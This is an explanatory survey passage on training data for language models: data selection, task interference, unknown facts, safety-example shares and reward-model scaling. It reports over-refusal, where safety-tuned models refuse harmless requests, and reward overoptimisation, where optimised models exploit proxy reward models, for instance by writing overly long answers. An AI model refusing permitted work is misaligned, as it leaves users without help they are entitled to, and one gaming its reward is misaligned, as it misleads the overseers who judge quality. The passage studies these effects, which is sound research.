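The main tests don't include a randomly chosen tenth of the data for comparison, so some of the gain may come simply from training on less data rather than from careful selection. Llama's results on school mathematics make this plausible. Training on all of Alpaca-GPT4 gave 47.5%, while five selection methods with different criteria all gave between 52% and 55%. With WizardLM, however, both models did better at mathematics when trained on the full set.

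A smaller medical experiment did include a random baseline. With 30% of the data, the method beat random selection on all six scores, by 2.5 to 20 points. Training on the full medical set still scored higher on three of the six, so the method selected useful examples but sometimes left out knowledge that the full set covered.

The experiments also count against the simpler rule of keeping the hardest examples. In Alpaca-GPT4, the most difficult tenth and the most influential tenth shared only 10% of their examples, the overlap expected from two unrelated rankings. Variety mattered more, as removing the clustering in step 2 showed. With clustering, a judge compared Llama trained on the selected set with the model trained on all of Alpaca-GPT4, and the selected set's wins exceeded its losses by 21.5% of the prompts. Without clustering, the margin fell to 14%.

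### Coverage and depth

In *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) try to explain a demonstration set's value with two properties. Coverage is the range of requests in the set, and depth is how much a model can learn from each example.

To measure coverage, they placed a pool of 2 million instructions on a two-dimensional map, with similar instructions close together, and divided the map into a grid of 500 by 500 cells. A set's coverage is the number of cells it occupies. They estimate the depth of example $j$ as

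$$\widehat{\text{ID}}_j = \frac{\delta_j}{T_j} \times n_j$$

$\delta_j$ is the base model's loss on the example minus the loss of a model fine-tuned on a small random sample. $T_j$ is the answer's length in tokens, and $n_j$ is the number of skills and areas of knowledge that an automatic tagger assigns to the example. Losses are generally higher for creative writing than for mathematics, so the team ranked each example only against others in the same part of the map.

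In one study, researchers fine-tuned a base model on each of 36 sets of 20,000 instructions that differed in coverage and depth. Coverage and depth together explained over 70% of the variation in loss on held-out instructions, and more of either was associated with lower loss. Every set was the same size, so size can't explain the differences. However, the 70% figure is a little less impressive than it sounds, because the depth measure is itself built from reductions in loss and the held-out instructions came from the same pool as the training sets.

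The team's selection experiments are a more independent test. The team divided the map into one cell for each example it wanted and took the deepest example from each. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen-Math-7B on MATH, a set of competition problems, after training on examples from a pool of about 650,000.

| Selection method | 20,000 examples | 50,000 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
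| Random | 56.4% | 59.1% | 58.6% |
| Coverage and depth | 62.2% | 63.6% | 64.9% |

Training on 20,000 chosen examples worked better than training on 100,000 random ones. On general instructions, the method still outperformed random selection at sizes up to 500,000 examples. Deita, a popular method that selects complex, varied and high-quality examples, lost its advantage over random selection as the selected set grew, and sometimes did worse. One reason is that Deita's selections covered less of the map than random ones.

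An overlapping team used the same two ideas to write new demonstrations. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instruction Sets*, labelled about 7 million existing examples by the skills and knowledge they require. They picked out about 1.2 million that were rare, hard or needed several skills at once, and had a language model develop them into harder versions. They also looked for gaps in a model trained on the data and generated questions to fill them. The resulting 1.46 million demonstrations gave Llama 3 8B a score of 36.2 on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares answers with those of a version of GPT-4. The same base model scored much lower with other public sets, and their size was a poor guide to the result:

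| Training set for Llama 3 8B | Demonstrations | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard (harder prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evol-Instruct | 143,000 | 8.5 | 5.1 |
| Magpie | 300,000 | 22.7 | 14.9 |
| WildChat | 652,000 | 14.6 | 8.7 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | 1 million | 12.9 | 8.2 |
| GenQA | 6.47 million | 9.1 | 3.0 |

GenQA is more than twenty times as large as Magpie but did far worse. These sets also differ in who or what wrote the answers, so the table can't show that coverage and depth caused the difference in performance.

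### What selection costs

Scoring a large dataset takes computing power that could have gone into training on more of it. Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, therefore charge both costs to the same budget:

$$\max_{S \subseteq D} P(S) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C_{\text{train}}(S) + \sum_{x \in D} C_{\text{score}}(x) \leq K$$

$P(S)$ is the performance after training on the selected set $S$, and $K$ is the total compute available. The sum runs over the whole dataset $D$, because a method has to score even the examples it rejects.

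The researchers trained more than 600 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on instruction data, selecting the data each time for one target task. The table compares the compute needed to score the dataset, about 100 million tokens, with the compute needed to train on all of it once. The percentages are based on the researchers' figures for the compute each method uses and the compute needed per training token.

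| Method | What it compares | Cost relative to one pass, 7B model | Cost relative to one pass, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | words shared with examples of the target task | about 0% | about 0% |
| Embedding | vectors from a small model | 1% | 0.1% |
| Perplexity | how well a 7B model predicts each example | 33% | 3% |
| LESS | how each example would change a 7B model's parameters | 176% | 16% |

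When Yin and Rush counted only training compute, LESS chose the best examples. With a 7B model, however, running LESS takes more compute than training on all the data. For the same total compute, BM25 and embeddings gave better results at 7B and 13B. The methods that need more compute did better only at 70B, where a 7B model still scored the examples. From fitted curves, Yin and Rush estimate that perplexity becomes worthwhile when the trained model is about 5 times as large as the scoring model, and LESS at about 10 times. Han and Huang's method tests each candidate on several probes, so it should need more compute than perplexity with a scoring model of the same size.

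The objection is strongest for someone who will train one small model once. A developer can also spread the compute over many models, although with a 7B model, LESS had to be used for 20 different tasks before it outperformed the lower-compute methods.

The best examples may also depend on the compute budget. Wan, Zhang and Jin (2025), in *Computational Budget Should Be Considered in Data Selection*, cite earlier studies in which no selection method consistently beat the others, or even random selection, at every budget. To illustrate why, they train a small network to learn a curve made of a straight line and a ripple. Points that showed only the line gave better results after a little training, but points that also showed the ripple gave better results after more. This is a toy problem that doesn't involve language, but like the reversal at 70B, the result suggests that a ranking of examples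 made at one budget can be wrong at another.

### Interference between tasks

Training on one set of good demonstrations can reduce what a model learns from another. In *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data*, Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA models on worked mathematics solutions, programming exercises and ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. They tried each set alone, all three mixed, and three ways of training in stages. The table includes two of the staged methods and gives the percentage of mathematics and programming problems each model solved, and GPT-4's grade out of 10 for its general conversation.

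| Training | 7B maths | 7B code | 7B general | 33B maths | 33B code | 33B general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the matching set | 49.1 | 18.4 | 5.88 | 57.9 | 26.8 | 6.63 |
| All three mixed | 47.5 | 14.6 | 5.76 | 56.7 | 18.9 | 6.07 |
| Code, then maths, then general | 31.4 | 15.9 | 5.72 | 47.3 | 24.8 | 6.73 |
| Code and maths, then general with a little of both | 41.9 | 17.7 | 6.08 | 56.4 | 25.0 | 6.73 |

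Mixing the full sets lowered all six scores, most of them only slightly. The only large loss was at 33B, where the model solved about 13 fewer of the programming test's 164 problems. The 13B model, by contrast, got slightly better at programming with the mixture. With only 1/256 of each set, mixing generally helped, so mixing hurts once each skill has plenty of its own data.

Demonstrations seem to conflict more when they teach different ways of doing the same task than when they teach unrelated tasks. Adding conversations from ShareGPT barely affected mathematics scores but made programming scores fluctuate. ShareGPT contains a lot of code in a different style from the programming exercises, and the conflict shrank when the team removed the code and mathematics from it.

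Dong and colleagues conclude that the amount of each kind of data matters more than the ratio between them. Their experiment can't fully separate the two effects, because they varied the ratio by holding one source fixed and shrinking the other, which also changed the total.

When trained on one skill after another, the model lost much of its mathematical ability while learning general conversation. The two-stage recipe in the last row reduces this loss by keeping 1/256 of the mathematics and code data in the final stage. For the 33B model, this recovered nearly all of its mathematical ability.

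Some recent developers train the skills separately for longer. The K2-Horizon team trained separate copies of its largest model in different domains, then merged them. *Command A* (2025), about a model from the company Cohere, also describes separate expert models, including one for safety.

### Facts the model did not know

A correct, well-written demonstration can still do harm if it contains a fact that the base model never learned. Training on it may teach the model a general habit of stating things it has no basis for.

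Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), using factual questions and PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google. They asked the model each question with ten different sets of worked examples, taking its most likely answer and 16 random samples each time. If none of these answers was right, they counted the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the resulting models on other questions.

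The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on separate validation questions peaked, after 5 to 10 epochs, the model had learned few of the unknown facts and they did almost no damage. The damage came with further training, and a linear formula describes it well:

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}$$

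$N_{\text{kn}}$ and $N_{\text{unk}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown training facts that the model has learned to answer, and $|D|$ is the size of the training set. If half the set is unknown and the model has learned only the known half, the formula predicts an accuracy of 40.6%. If the model then learns the unknown half too, the predicted accuracy falls to 36.4%.

In the extreme case, the team trained a model entirely on unknown facts and tested it on questions that the base model had always answered correctly. The fine-tuned model got 95.6% of them right at the early stopping point and 55.8% after 50 epochs. Repeating a small set many times worked well for reasoning traces, but it is evidently risky when the set contains new facts.

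Training on facts the model sometimes got right gave the best overall accuracy, 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for training only on the facts it knew best. A developer who filters out unknown facts should therefore keep those the model sometimes gets right.

The overall share of unknown facts does not fully measure the risk. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented people with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study. They taught a small model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, some of these facts in extra pretraining and held others back, so they knew which facts were new to it. When they replaced all the training facts of one kind, such as fields of study, with unknown ones, accuracy on that kind of question fell by more than half. It also fell on the other kinds and on real questions drawn from Wikidata, a public database.

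A few facts the model didn't know did relatively little harm when the training data also included familiar facts of the same kind. Without those familiar facts, even a few unknown ones caused many wrong answers. This suggests that a developer adding a completely new subject should include some facts about it that the model already knows, if there are any.

Dang and colleagues trace the errors to attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier word affects the next. After training on unknown facts, the models gave less weight to the person's name and more to the surrounding wording. Adding a small number of known facts near the end of training restored much of the lost attention and accuracy. Both teams count wrong answers to short questions as invented, so their results may not apply directly to long answers or to models that can decline to answer.

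### The share of safety examples

Most instruction sets contain few harmful requests, and a model trained only to be helpful will often comply with them. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples, most of which paired a harmful request with a refusal, to 20,000 general demonstrations from Alpaca. Adding a few hundred, about 3% of the set, made LLaMA 7B substantially safer without a significant loss on standard benchmarks. Adding more made the model refuse harmless requests that sounded dangerous, such as how to kill weeds. The test for these mistaken refusals had only 50 prompts, so it shows the direction of the trade-off more reliably than its size.

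Later experiments use larger shares. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) describes a set of 2,000 demonstrations, of which 200 (10%) are safety examples. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) combined 256 safety examples with 1,024 general ones, making the safety share 20%. They kept that share constant and changed only the wording of the safety answers, which usually open with a stock refusal and then explain what is wrong with the request. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B complied with requests from two harmful sets and two harmless ones. A good model would score low in the first column and high in the second.

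| Safety answers in training | Complied with harmful requests | Complied with harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, then reason | 2% and 2% | 39% and 41% |
| Refusal only | 3% and 2% | 48% and 44% |
| Reason, then refusal | 2% and 4% | 60% and 54% |
| Reason only | 2% and 6% | 71% and 60% |
| Reason that names the harmful act | 4% and 5% | 80% and 72% |

Removing the stock refusal made the model far more willing to answer harmless requests. Kim and Kim argue that a fixed opening phrase teaches the model to react to alarming words, whereas an explanation makes it use the meaning of the request. Compliance with harmful requests also rose slightly. For Mistral 7B, which showed the same pattern, it went from 1% and 0% to 4% and 6%. On tests that disguise harmful requests to get past a model's training, removing the refusal made almost no difference to either model.

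With the same number of safety examples, the rate of needless refusals can vary by a factor of two or more, so a recommended percentage is of little use without knowing what answers the examples contain. Developers can also adjust the balance after SFT. Cohere's team divided its safety data into requests the model should refuse and requests it should answer. *Command A* reports that SFT was the more efficient way to make the model safer, but that training on preference pairs was crucial for limiting needless refusals, at both 8 and 111 billion parameters.

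## How many human comparisons does a reward model need?

A reward model needs a few thousand comparisons to predict preferences much better than chance, and early assistants used between about sixteen thousand and about a million. In that range, doubling the number of comparisons typically adds one or two percentage points of accuracy on answers like those in the training data, and sometimes adds nothing on other tests. Which answers people compare, and how carefully they judge them, often matters more than how many comparisons they make.

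### Early measurements

In 2021 OpenAI trained WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web before answering a question. OpenAI used about 16,000 comparisons to train the reward model and kept another 5,500 for testing. The reward model's accuracy is the share of test pairs in which it gives the higher score to the answer people preferred, so guessing gives 50%. Each doubling of the comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, while doubling the reward model's parameters raised it by about 0.4 points.

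OpenAI also found that doubling the number of demonstrations raised the average score of WebGPT's answers by about 0.13, as measured by a separate 175B reward model. If one answer scores 0.13 higher than another, people should prefer it about 53% of the time. This gain and the gain from more comparisons are in different units, so they don't show which kind of data is better value for money.

Anthropic collected a larger set the following year. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, fitted a formula to the accuracy of reward models trained on the helpfulness part of the data:

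$$A \approx 0.72 + 0.015\,\log\frac{D}{80{,}000} + 0.007\,\log\frac{P}{10^{11}}$$

Here, $A$ is the reward model's accuracy, $D$ is the number of comparisons and $P$ is the number of parameters in the model. The formula doesn't specify the logarithm's base, but elsewhere the same paper gives log(64) as about 4.2, which is the natural logarithm. Doubling $D$ therefore adds 0.015 × 0.693, or about 1.0 percentage point, and doubling $P$ adds about half a point. Raising accuracy from 72% to 80% by adding data alone would take roughly 200 times as many comparisons, or 17 million. Accuracy must level off at some point, since people often disagree about which answer is better.

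The fit describes one dataset and one training method. Bai and colleagues estimated the effect of $D$ mainly from learning curves within a single pass over the data. They had already trained the reward models on comparisons built from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, which are not counted in $D$. When they trained on comparisons between summaries instead, accuracy changed abruptly somewhere between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters, and no simple formula fit the results.

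### More data on a broader test

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, cite two earlier results that suggest different answers. Reward models for summaries gained about 1.1 points each time the number of comparisons doubled, up to 65,000, whereas Meta's reward models for Llama 2 were still improving at 2.9 million. To find out how much the dataset matters, Shen et al. trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 comparisons each.

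More data generally helped on held-out pairs from the same set, though the 7B models gained less from each doubling than the smaller models did. SafeRLHF, a set about safe and unsafe answers, produced the largest average gains, 2.4 to 4.7 points per doubling.

On RewardBench, however, a public test of reward models that covers chat, reasoning and safety, adding data often made no difference and sometimes lowered the score. The choice of dataset mattered more. One dataset was best for chat at every size, another for reasoning and a third for safety. Ten thousand examples from SafeRLHF outperformed 140,000 from Anthropic's HH-RLHF, presumably on safety, since HH-RLHF led on reasoning at every size. This resembles the comparison of InstructGPT's demonstrations with the much larger FLAN and T0 collections, in which only the smaller set matched the test.

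Shen and colleagues also reversed 30% of the labels at random. The reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, and most combinations of model and dataset kept over 90%. The team describes this as robust, but at the lower end, a model with a best accuracy of 65% would fall to about 51%, which is close to guessing. The damage was clearer in the predicted probabilities, which moved towards 50%. Accuracy depends only on which answer gets the higher score, but reinforcement learning also uses the size of the difference, so an accuracy test can miss some of the harm from bad labels.

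With the training set held at a fixed size, choosing pairs of very different answers often helped the 350M model but made little difference to the larger models.

### Millions of comparisons

Since 2025, developers have trained reward models on tens of millions of comparisons, mostly without asking people to label them. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million pairs from public sources and kept 26 million after checking them.

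The checking had two stages. In the first, people verified a small set of pairs, using search engines and other tools. The team then tested the reward model on those pairs and retrieved similar unlabelled ones, up to eight for each pair the model got wrong and fewer where it was right and confident. A group of language models, prompted with examples of human judgements, labelled the retrieved pairs. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs. In the second stage, which involved no people, the team used the resulting reward models and the language-model judges to filter or relabel the rest.

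In tests on an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs, training on 12 million additional unchecked pairs did not improve on the starting model. Scores kept rising as checked pairs were added, and after about 290,000 of them, a reward model with 8 billion parameters overtook the best previous open model, which had 70 billion. Adding the rejected pairs back with their labels reversed helped further, so many of the original labels must have been wrong.

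The quality of the human labelling also made a large difference. In a test of the first round, the starting model scored 71.0 on average. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised this to 71.4. Giving them notes on what a good answer should contain raised it to 72.1, and the full procedure, including search and other tools, raised it to 74.2. Filtering by language models alone, without human examples, added 0.1. These are single runs, and some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, but the full procedure improved the score by eight times as much as the most basic labelling, which is hard to dismiss.

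The final scores depend on the starting model as well as the data. The same 26 million pairs gave an average of 85.8 with Llama 3.1 8B and 79.3 with Qwen3 8B.

People also leave comparisons behind without being hired to make them. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, built 15 million pairs from votes on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, by treating the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and measured the loss on three kinds of test:

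- On answers with planted errors or other hidden flaws, the loss fell steadily with more data at every model size.
- On questions with a correct answer, such as mathematics and programming, the 72B model improved consistently. The 7B model improved on some tests and got worse on others, and the 1.5B model didn't improve on any.
- On matters of taste, judged by chatbot users, trained annotators or GPT-4, the loss soon stopped falling and sometimes rose.

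Length partly explains the last result. Early in training, the reward model got 82% of pairs right when people had preferred the longer answer and 57% when they had preferred the shorter one. More data raised the 57% figure and left the 82% figure about the same, so the model was relying less on length. Some judges still favoured long answers, so on their tests this change looked like a failure to improve. Adjusting for style made the 72B model look better than the 7B one, but it didn't make scores improve with more data. Wang and colleagues leave this as an open problem.

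The Stack Exchange votes helped most when the reward model trained on them before a smaller set of conventional comparisons. The table gives the 72B model's style-adjusted accuracy after training on each of three such sets. Each cell lists the accuracy without the votes, then with them.

| Final training set | Pairs | Chatbot users' preferences | Correct mathematics | Correct code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
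| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 64.8%, 66.7% | 69.9%, 77.2% | 60.8%, 69.3% |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 65.1%, 66.9% | 72.8%, 78.2% | 67.3%, 70.2% |
| RLHFlow | 800,000 | 68.1%, 68.9% | 79.4%, 83.0% | 72.2%, 73.5% |

With the votes, 7,000 carefully labelled pairs gave better results on all three tests than 100,000 pairs without them, but didn't match 800,000. The sets also differ in who or what labelled them (a machine labelled UltraFeedback), so comparing them can't isolate the effect of size. Still, the results suggest that a developer with few expensive comparisons can use cheap, loosely related ones in place of many more.

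The source of the votes also mattered. A 7B model trained on 800,000 pairs from a single site scored 84.4 on RewardBench with Stack Exchange, 77.0 with Reddit and 69.0 with Quora. Votes from Stack Exchange's mathematics section alone gave 83.3, so a model can evidently learn fairly general preferences from a narrow subject.

### Overoptimisation

Developers want a reward model that stays reliable while another model is trained to maximize its scores. Accuracy on held-out pairs measures this only indirectly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how that reliability breaks down.

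"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used InstructGPT's 6B reward model as a "gold" model in place of human judges, because checking real quality throughout training would have required an enormous number of human judgements. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The study held back 10,000 of these for testing, trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the rest, and optimised answers against each proxy. The gold model could then be used at any point to check whether the answers had really improved.

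They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a model writes $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This needs no further training, and its KL divergence from the original model has a simple formula, $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

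The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ is the rate at which optimisation helps at first, and $\beta$ is how quickly that benefit shrinks. For best-of-$n$, the gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where it equals $\alpha^2/4\beta$. If a better proxy has the same $\alpha$ but half the $\beta$, its peak is twice as high, and the model can move four times as far in KL divergence before reaching it. Beyond the peak, the proxy score keeps rising while the gold reward falls.

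Gao and colleagues connect the two constants with two kinds of error. Any proxy score contains some noise, and the highest score is partly high because of that noise, so real quality rises more slowly than the score. This noise alone would never make quality fall. Quality probably falls because the proxy gives wrong scores to answers unlike any in the comparisons. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may reward length without limit, and a model optimised against it will eventually write answers that are far too long.

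More comparisons raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxy reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Above that, all of them improved, the larger ones generally faster. Training on the same comparisons four times did not change the gold reward, whereas using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. By contrast, repetition helped a great deal in supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces. The threshold of 2,000 is somewhat uncertain, because other experiments inside OpenAI had found that larger reward models needed less data to start improving.

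Bai and colleagues at Anthropic saw the same divergence with human labels. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and ran reinforcement learning against one while tracking the score from the other. The two scores agreed until the language model had trained on about 150,000 answers, after which the score used for training rose above the other. The test probably understates the problem, since two reward models trained on the same workers' choices are likely to share some mistakes.

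### How data and optimisation limit each other

Gao and colleagues had formulas for the effect of optimisation and of the proxy's size, but their results for the amount of data were too untidy for one. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply it. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, they find that the attainable gain grows roughly as

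$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit, so a developer gains nothing by letting the model move further from its starting point with few comparisons, or by collecting more comparisons while keeping the model close to it.

The result comes from a simplified picture in which training amounts to choosing an answer from a long list. Each answer $i$ has a true reward $R_i$, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. For any given prompt, each answer is suitable with probability $p$, so $p$ describes how far comparisons made for one prompt help with another. The dataset records which answer won in each of $M$ pairs, and whoever chose the pairs knew neither the rewards nor the prompts to come. The starting model picks a suitable answer without any knowledge of the rewards and so earns $\mu$ on average.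 The trained model has seen the comparisons and earns $\mu + \Delta$. Under these assumptions,

$$\Delta \;\leq\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof bounds the gain twice, once by $K$ and once by $M$. To earn a reward $d$ standard deviations above average, a model has to concentrate on answers that it originally gave with a probability of about $e^{-d^2/2}$. Concentrating on them costs a KL divergence of about $d^2/2$, so a budget of $K$ buys at most $d = \sqrt{2K}$. The exact version starts from an inequality that holds for every positive number $t$,

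$$\Delta \leq \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

and choosing $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$ makes the right-hand side as small as possible, which gives $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The bound by $M$ holds because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those gives only an average result. At best, the model picks the highest of about $2pM$ random draws. The highest of $N$ draws from a normal distribution is on average at most $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above the mean. This average maximum grows very slowly because each new draw is less likely to exceed all the previous ones. It is about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean for ten draws, 2.5 for a hundred and 3.2 for a thousand.

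Aouad and colleagues also show that one procedure comes close to this ceiling. It compares every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers (774 answers for 300,000 comparisons) to produce a complete ranking. For each prompt, it then draws about $e^K$ of the answers that suit it at random and chooses the highest-ranked. Ranking only $\sqrt{2M}$ answers makes the gain smaller by a factor of at most about $\sqrt{2}$ when $M$ and $K$ are large, because $\log\sqrt{M}$ is half of $\log M$. If the labels are noisy, the procedure ranks answers by their share of wins, and the errors average out as the number of answers grows.

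Suppose a developer with 600 comparisons collects 300,000, and that data are the limit throughout. The attainable gain rises by a factor of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log 300{,}000}{\log 600}} = \sqrt{\frac{12.6}{6.4}} \approx 1.4$$

Increasing the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000 makes the improvement 40% larger. Doubling $M$ from there to 600,000 would add less than 3%. Doubling the improvement requires raising $M$ to the fourth power, so starting from 600, it would take about 130 billion comparisons.

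### Testing the law

The experiment followed Gao and colleagues' design with newer models. A 70B model from Nvidia served as the gold reward model. The team took 1,000 English prompts from Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and had a 4B model write 600 answers to each, which gave 300 separate pairs per prompt, or 300,000 in all. They trained proxy reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on increasing amounts of these data, starting at 600 comparisons, and tested them on 128 other prompts with 8,192 answers each. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-$N$ sampling reached for any $N$ up to 8,192. In a second version, they reweighted the answers by proxy score to approximate the result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

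They then fitted curves of the form $a + b f(M)$ to ten points in each setting. The table shows $R^2$, the share of the variation that each curve explains.

| Proxy and labels | Method | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, consistent labels | best-of-$N$ | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy labels | best-of-$N$ | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
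| 1.7B, noisy labels | best-of-$N$ | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B, consistent labels | reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The curve kept the same shape in the noisy condition, where about a third of the labels reversed the gold model's preference. Growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fits badly in every condition. The evidence for the square root of the logarithm over the plain logarithm is much weaker. Statistical tests found no clear difference between the two with the 0.6B proxy, and consistently favoured the square root only for the larger proxies with consistent labels. It seems safe to conclude that returns diminish about as fast as a logarithm, but the exact exponent is uncertain.

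The factor of 1.4 is also less certain than the shape of the curve. The fitted curves have a free constant $a$, so a good fit doesn't confirm any particular ratio between gains. The ratio also depends on $p$. If $p$ is 0.005 (one answer in 200 suits a given prompt), the upper bound grows by a factor of about 2.0 between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, instead of 1.4.

There are signs that something like this happened in the experiment. Best-of-8,192 corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.0. If $p$ were 1, the gain should have levelled off at a few thousand comparisons, where that budget would have become the limit, but it kept rising. Either each prompt benefited from a small fraction of the comparisons, or the trained proxies learned much less from them than the ideal procedure would.

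The numbers of prompts and parameter updates also changed along the curve. The team increased $M$ by adding prompts, always with 300 pairs each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Parameter updates rose from one to 500. Gao and colleagues' test with four passes suggests that extra updates alone do little, but no test separates the effect of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts. Collecting one comparison on each of 300,000 prompts would be closer to what developers do, and might well give a different curve. InstructGPT's comparisons, for instance, covered tens of thousands of prompts.

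A more basic limitation is that the gold model both labelled the training data and graded the results, so the experiment measures how well a small model learns a large one's preferences. People are less consistent, and they don't always choose what they want. Gao and colleagues also name this source of error as the main omission from their own study. The team used the gold scores to pick the best $N$ too, whereas a developer would have to guess where the peak lies or pay people to find it. The experiment didn't include training by reinforcement learning, and Aouad and colleagues list human preferences and actual training as the next things to test.

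Real rewards don't have to follow a normal distribution, either. In the four prompts the team examined, the gold scores had a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones, but the curve still fitted. However, the slow, endless growth in the theory requires that a better answer always exists, which isn't true for questions whose answers are simply right or wrong.

### Comparing better answers

The law assumes that someone chooses all the pairs in advance. Developers can instead train a model, collect comparisons between its improved answers, and train a new reward model on the old and new comparisons together. The new comparisons cover the kind of answers that were missing from the old reward model's training data, which is where overoptimisation causes harm.

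Bai and colleagues compared two reward models trained on about the same number of comparisons. The first was trained on about 44,000 comparisons between answers from Anthropic's initial model. The second was trained on about 15,000 of those, 15,000 between answers selected as the best of several using an earlier reward model, and 15,000 between answers from models already trained with RLHF. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the assistant trained with the second reward model. At least in this setting, then, part of a fixed labelling budget should go to comparisons between the improved model's answers.

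Answers become harder to tell apart as they improve, so a reward model's accuracy can fall on newer data even if the data are no worse. Anthropic's final reward model was right on 74% of held-out pairs from the initial model, 70% of pairs from the selected answers and 67% of pairs from the RLHF models.

Gao and colleagues use their formula for reinforcement learning to estimate the benefit of collecting fresh comparisons in several rounds. If $k$ rounds split the distance $d$ equally, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same throughout, the final gold reward increases by $\beta d \log k$. Four rounds would therefore add twice as much as two. They didn't test this, and the formula must fail once the rounds become very short.

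### Many pairs from one ranking

Counts of comparisons can also be misleading when people rank several answers at once, as OpenAI's contractors did for InstructGPT. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, but these aren't 36 independent judgements, because if A ranks above B and B above C, then A must rank above C. Nine answers can be ranked in 362,880 ways, or about $2^{18.5}$, so the whole ranking contains no more information than 18 or 19 yes-or-no judgements.

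This redundancy explains why the reward model overfitted when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together. After shuffling, the eight pairs that contain a given answer fall in different training steps, so the model adjusts its parameters on that answer up to eight times in one nominal pass. Reward models of this kind tended to overfit after a single pass anyway. By the third or fourth encounter, the model can get the pair right by memorizing that this answer usually wins instead of learning what makes it good, which doesn't help it judge new answers.

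Putting all 36 pairs into one training step prevents this. Each prompt then contributes a single update, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, so the model scores every answer before adjusting to any of the results. This also saves computation because the model processes each answer only once.

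## How many prompts does reinforcement learning need, and of what kind?

A model can learn a lot from very few RL prompts if it nearly has the skill already. For one small mathematics model, training on a single problem helped almost as much as training on 1,209. Conversational ability keeps improving as the number of prompts grows from one thousand to five thousand, though much of that gain may come from longer training. A developer can add five million prompts and gain nothing because the scoring system isn't accurate enough.

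### Reusing a prompt

Reusing an RL prompt produces new training material because the model's own answers change as it learns, whereas a demonstration always supplies the same answer.

What the model learns from a prompt depends on how much its answers differ in quality. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common alternative to PPO, the model writes $G$ answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rest:

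$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

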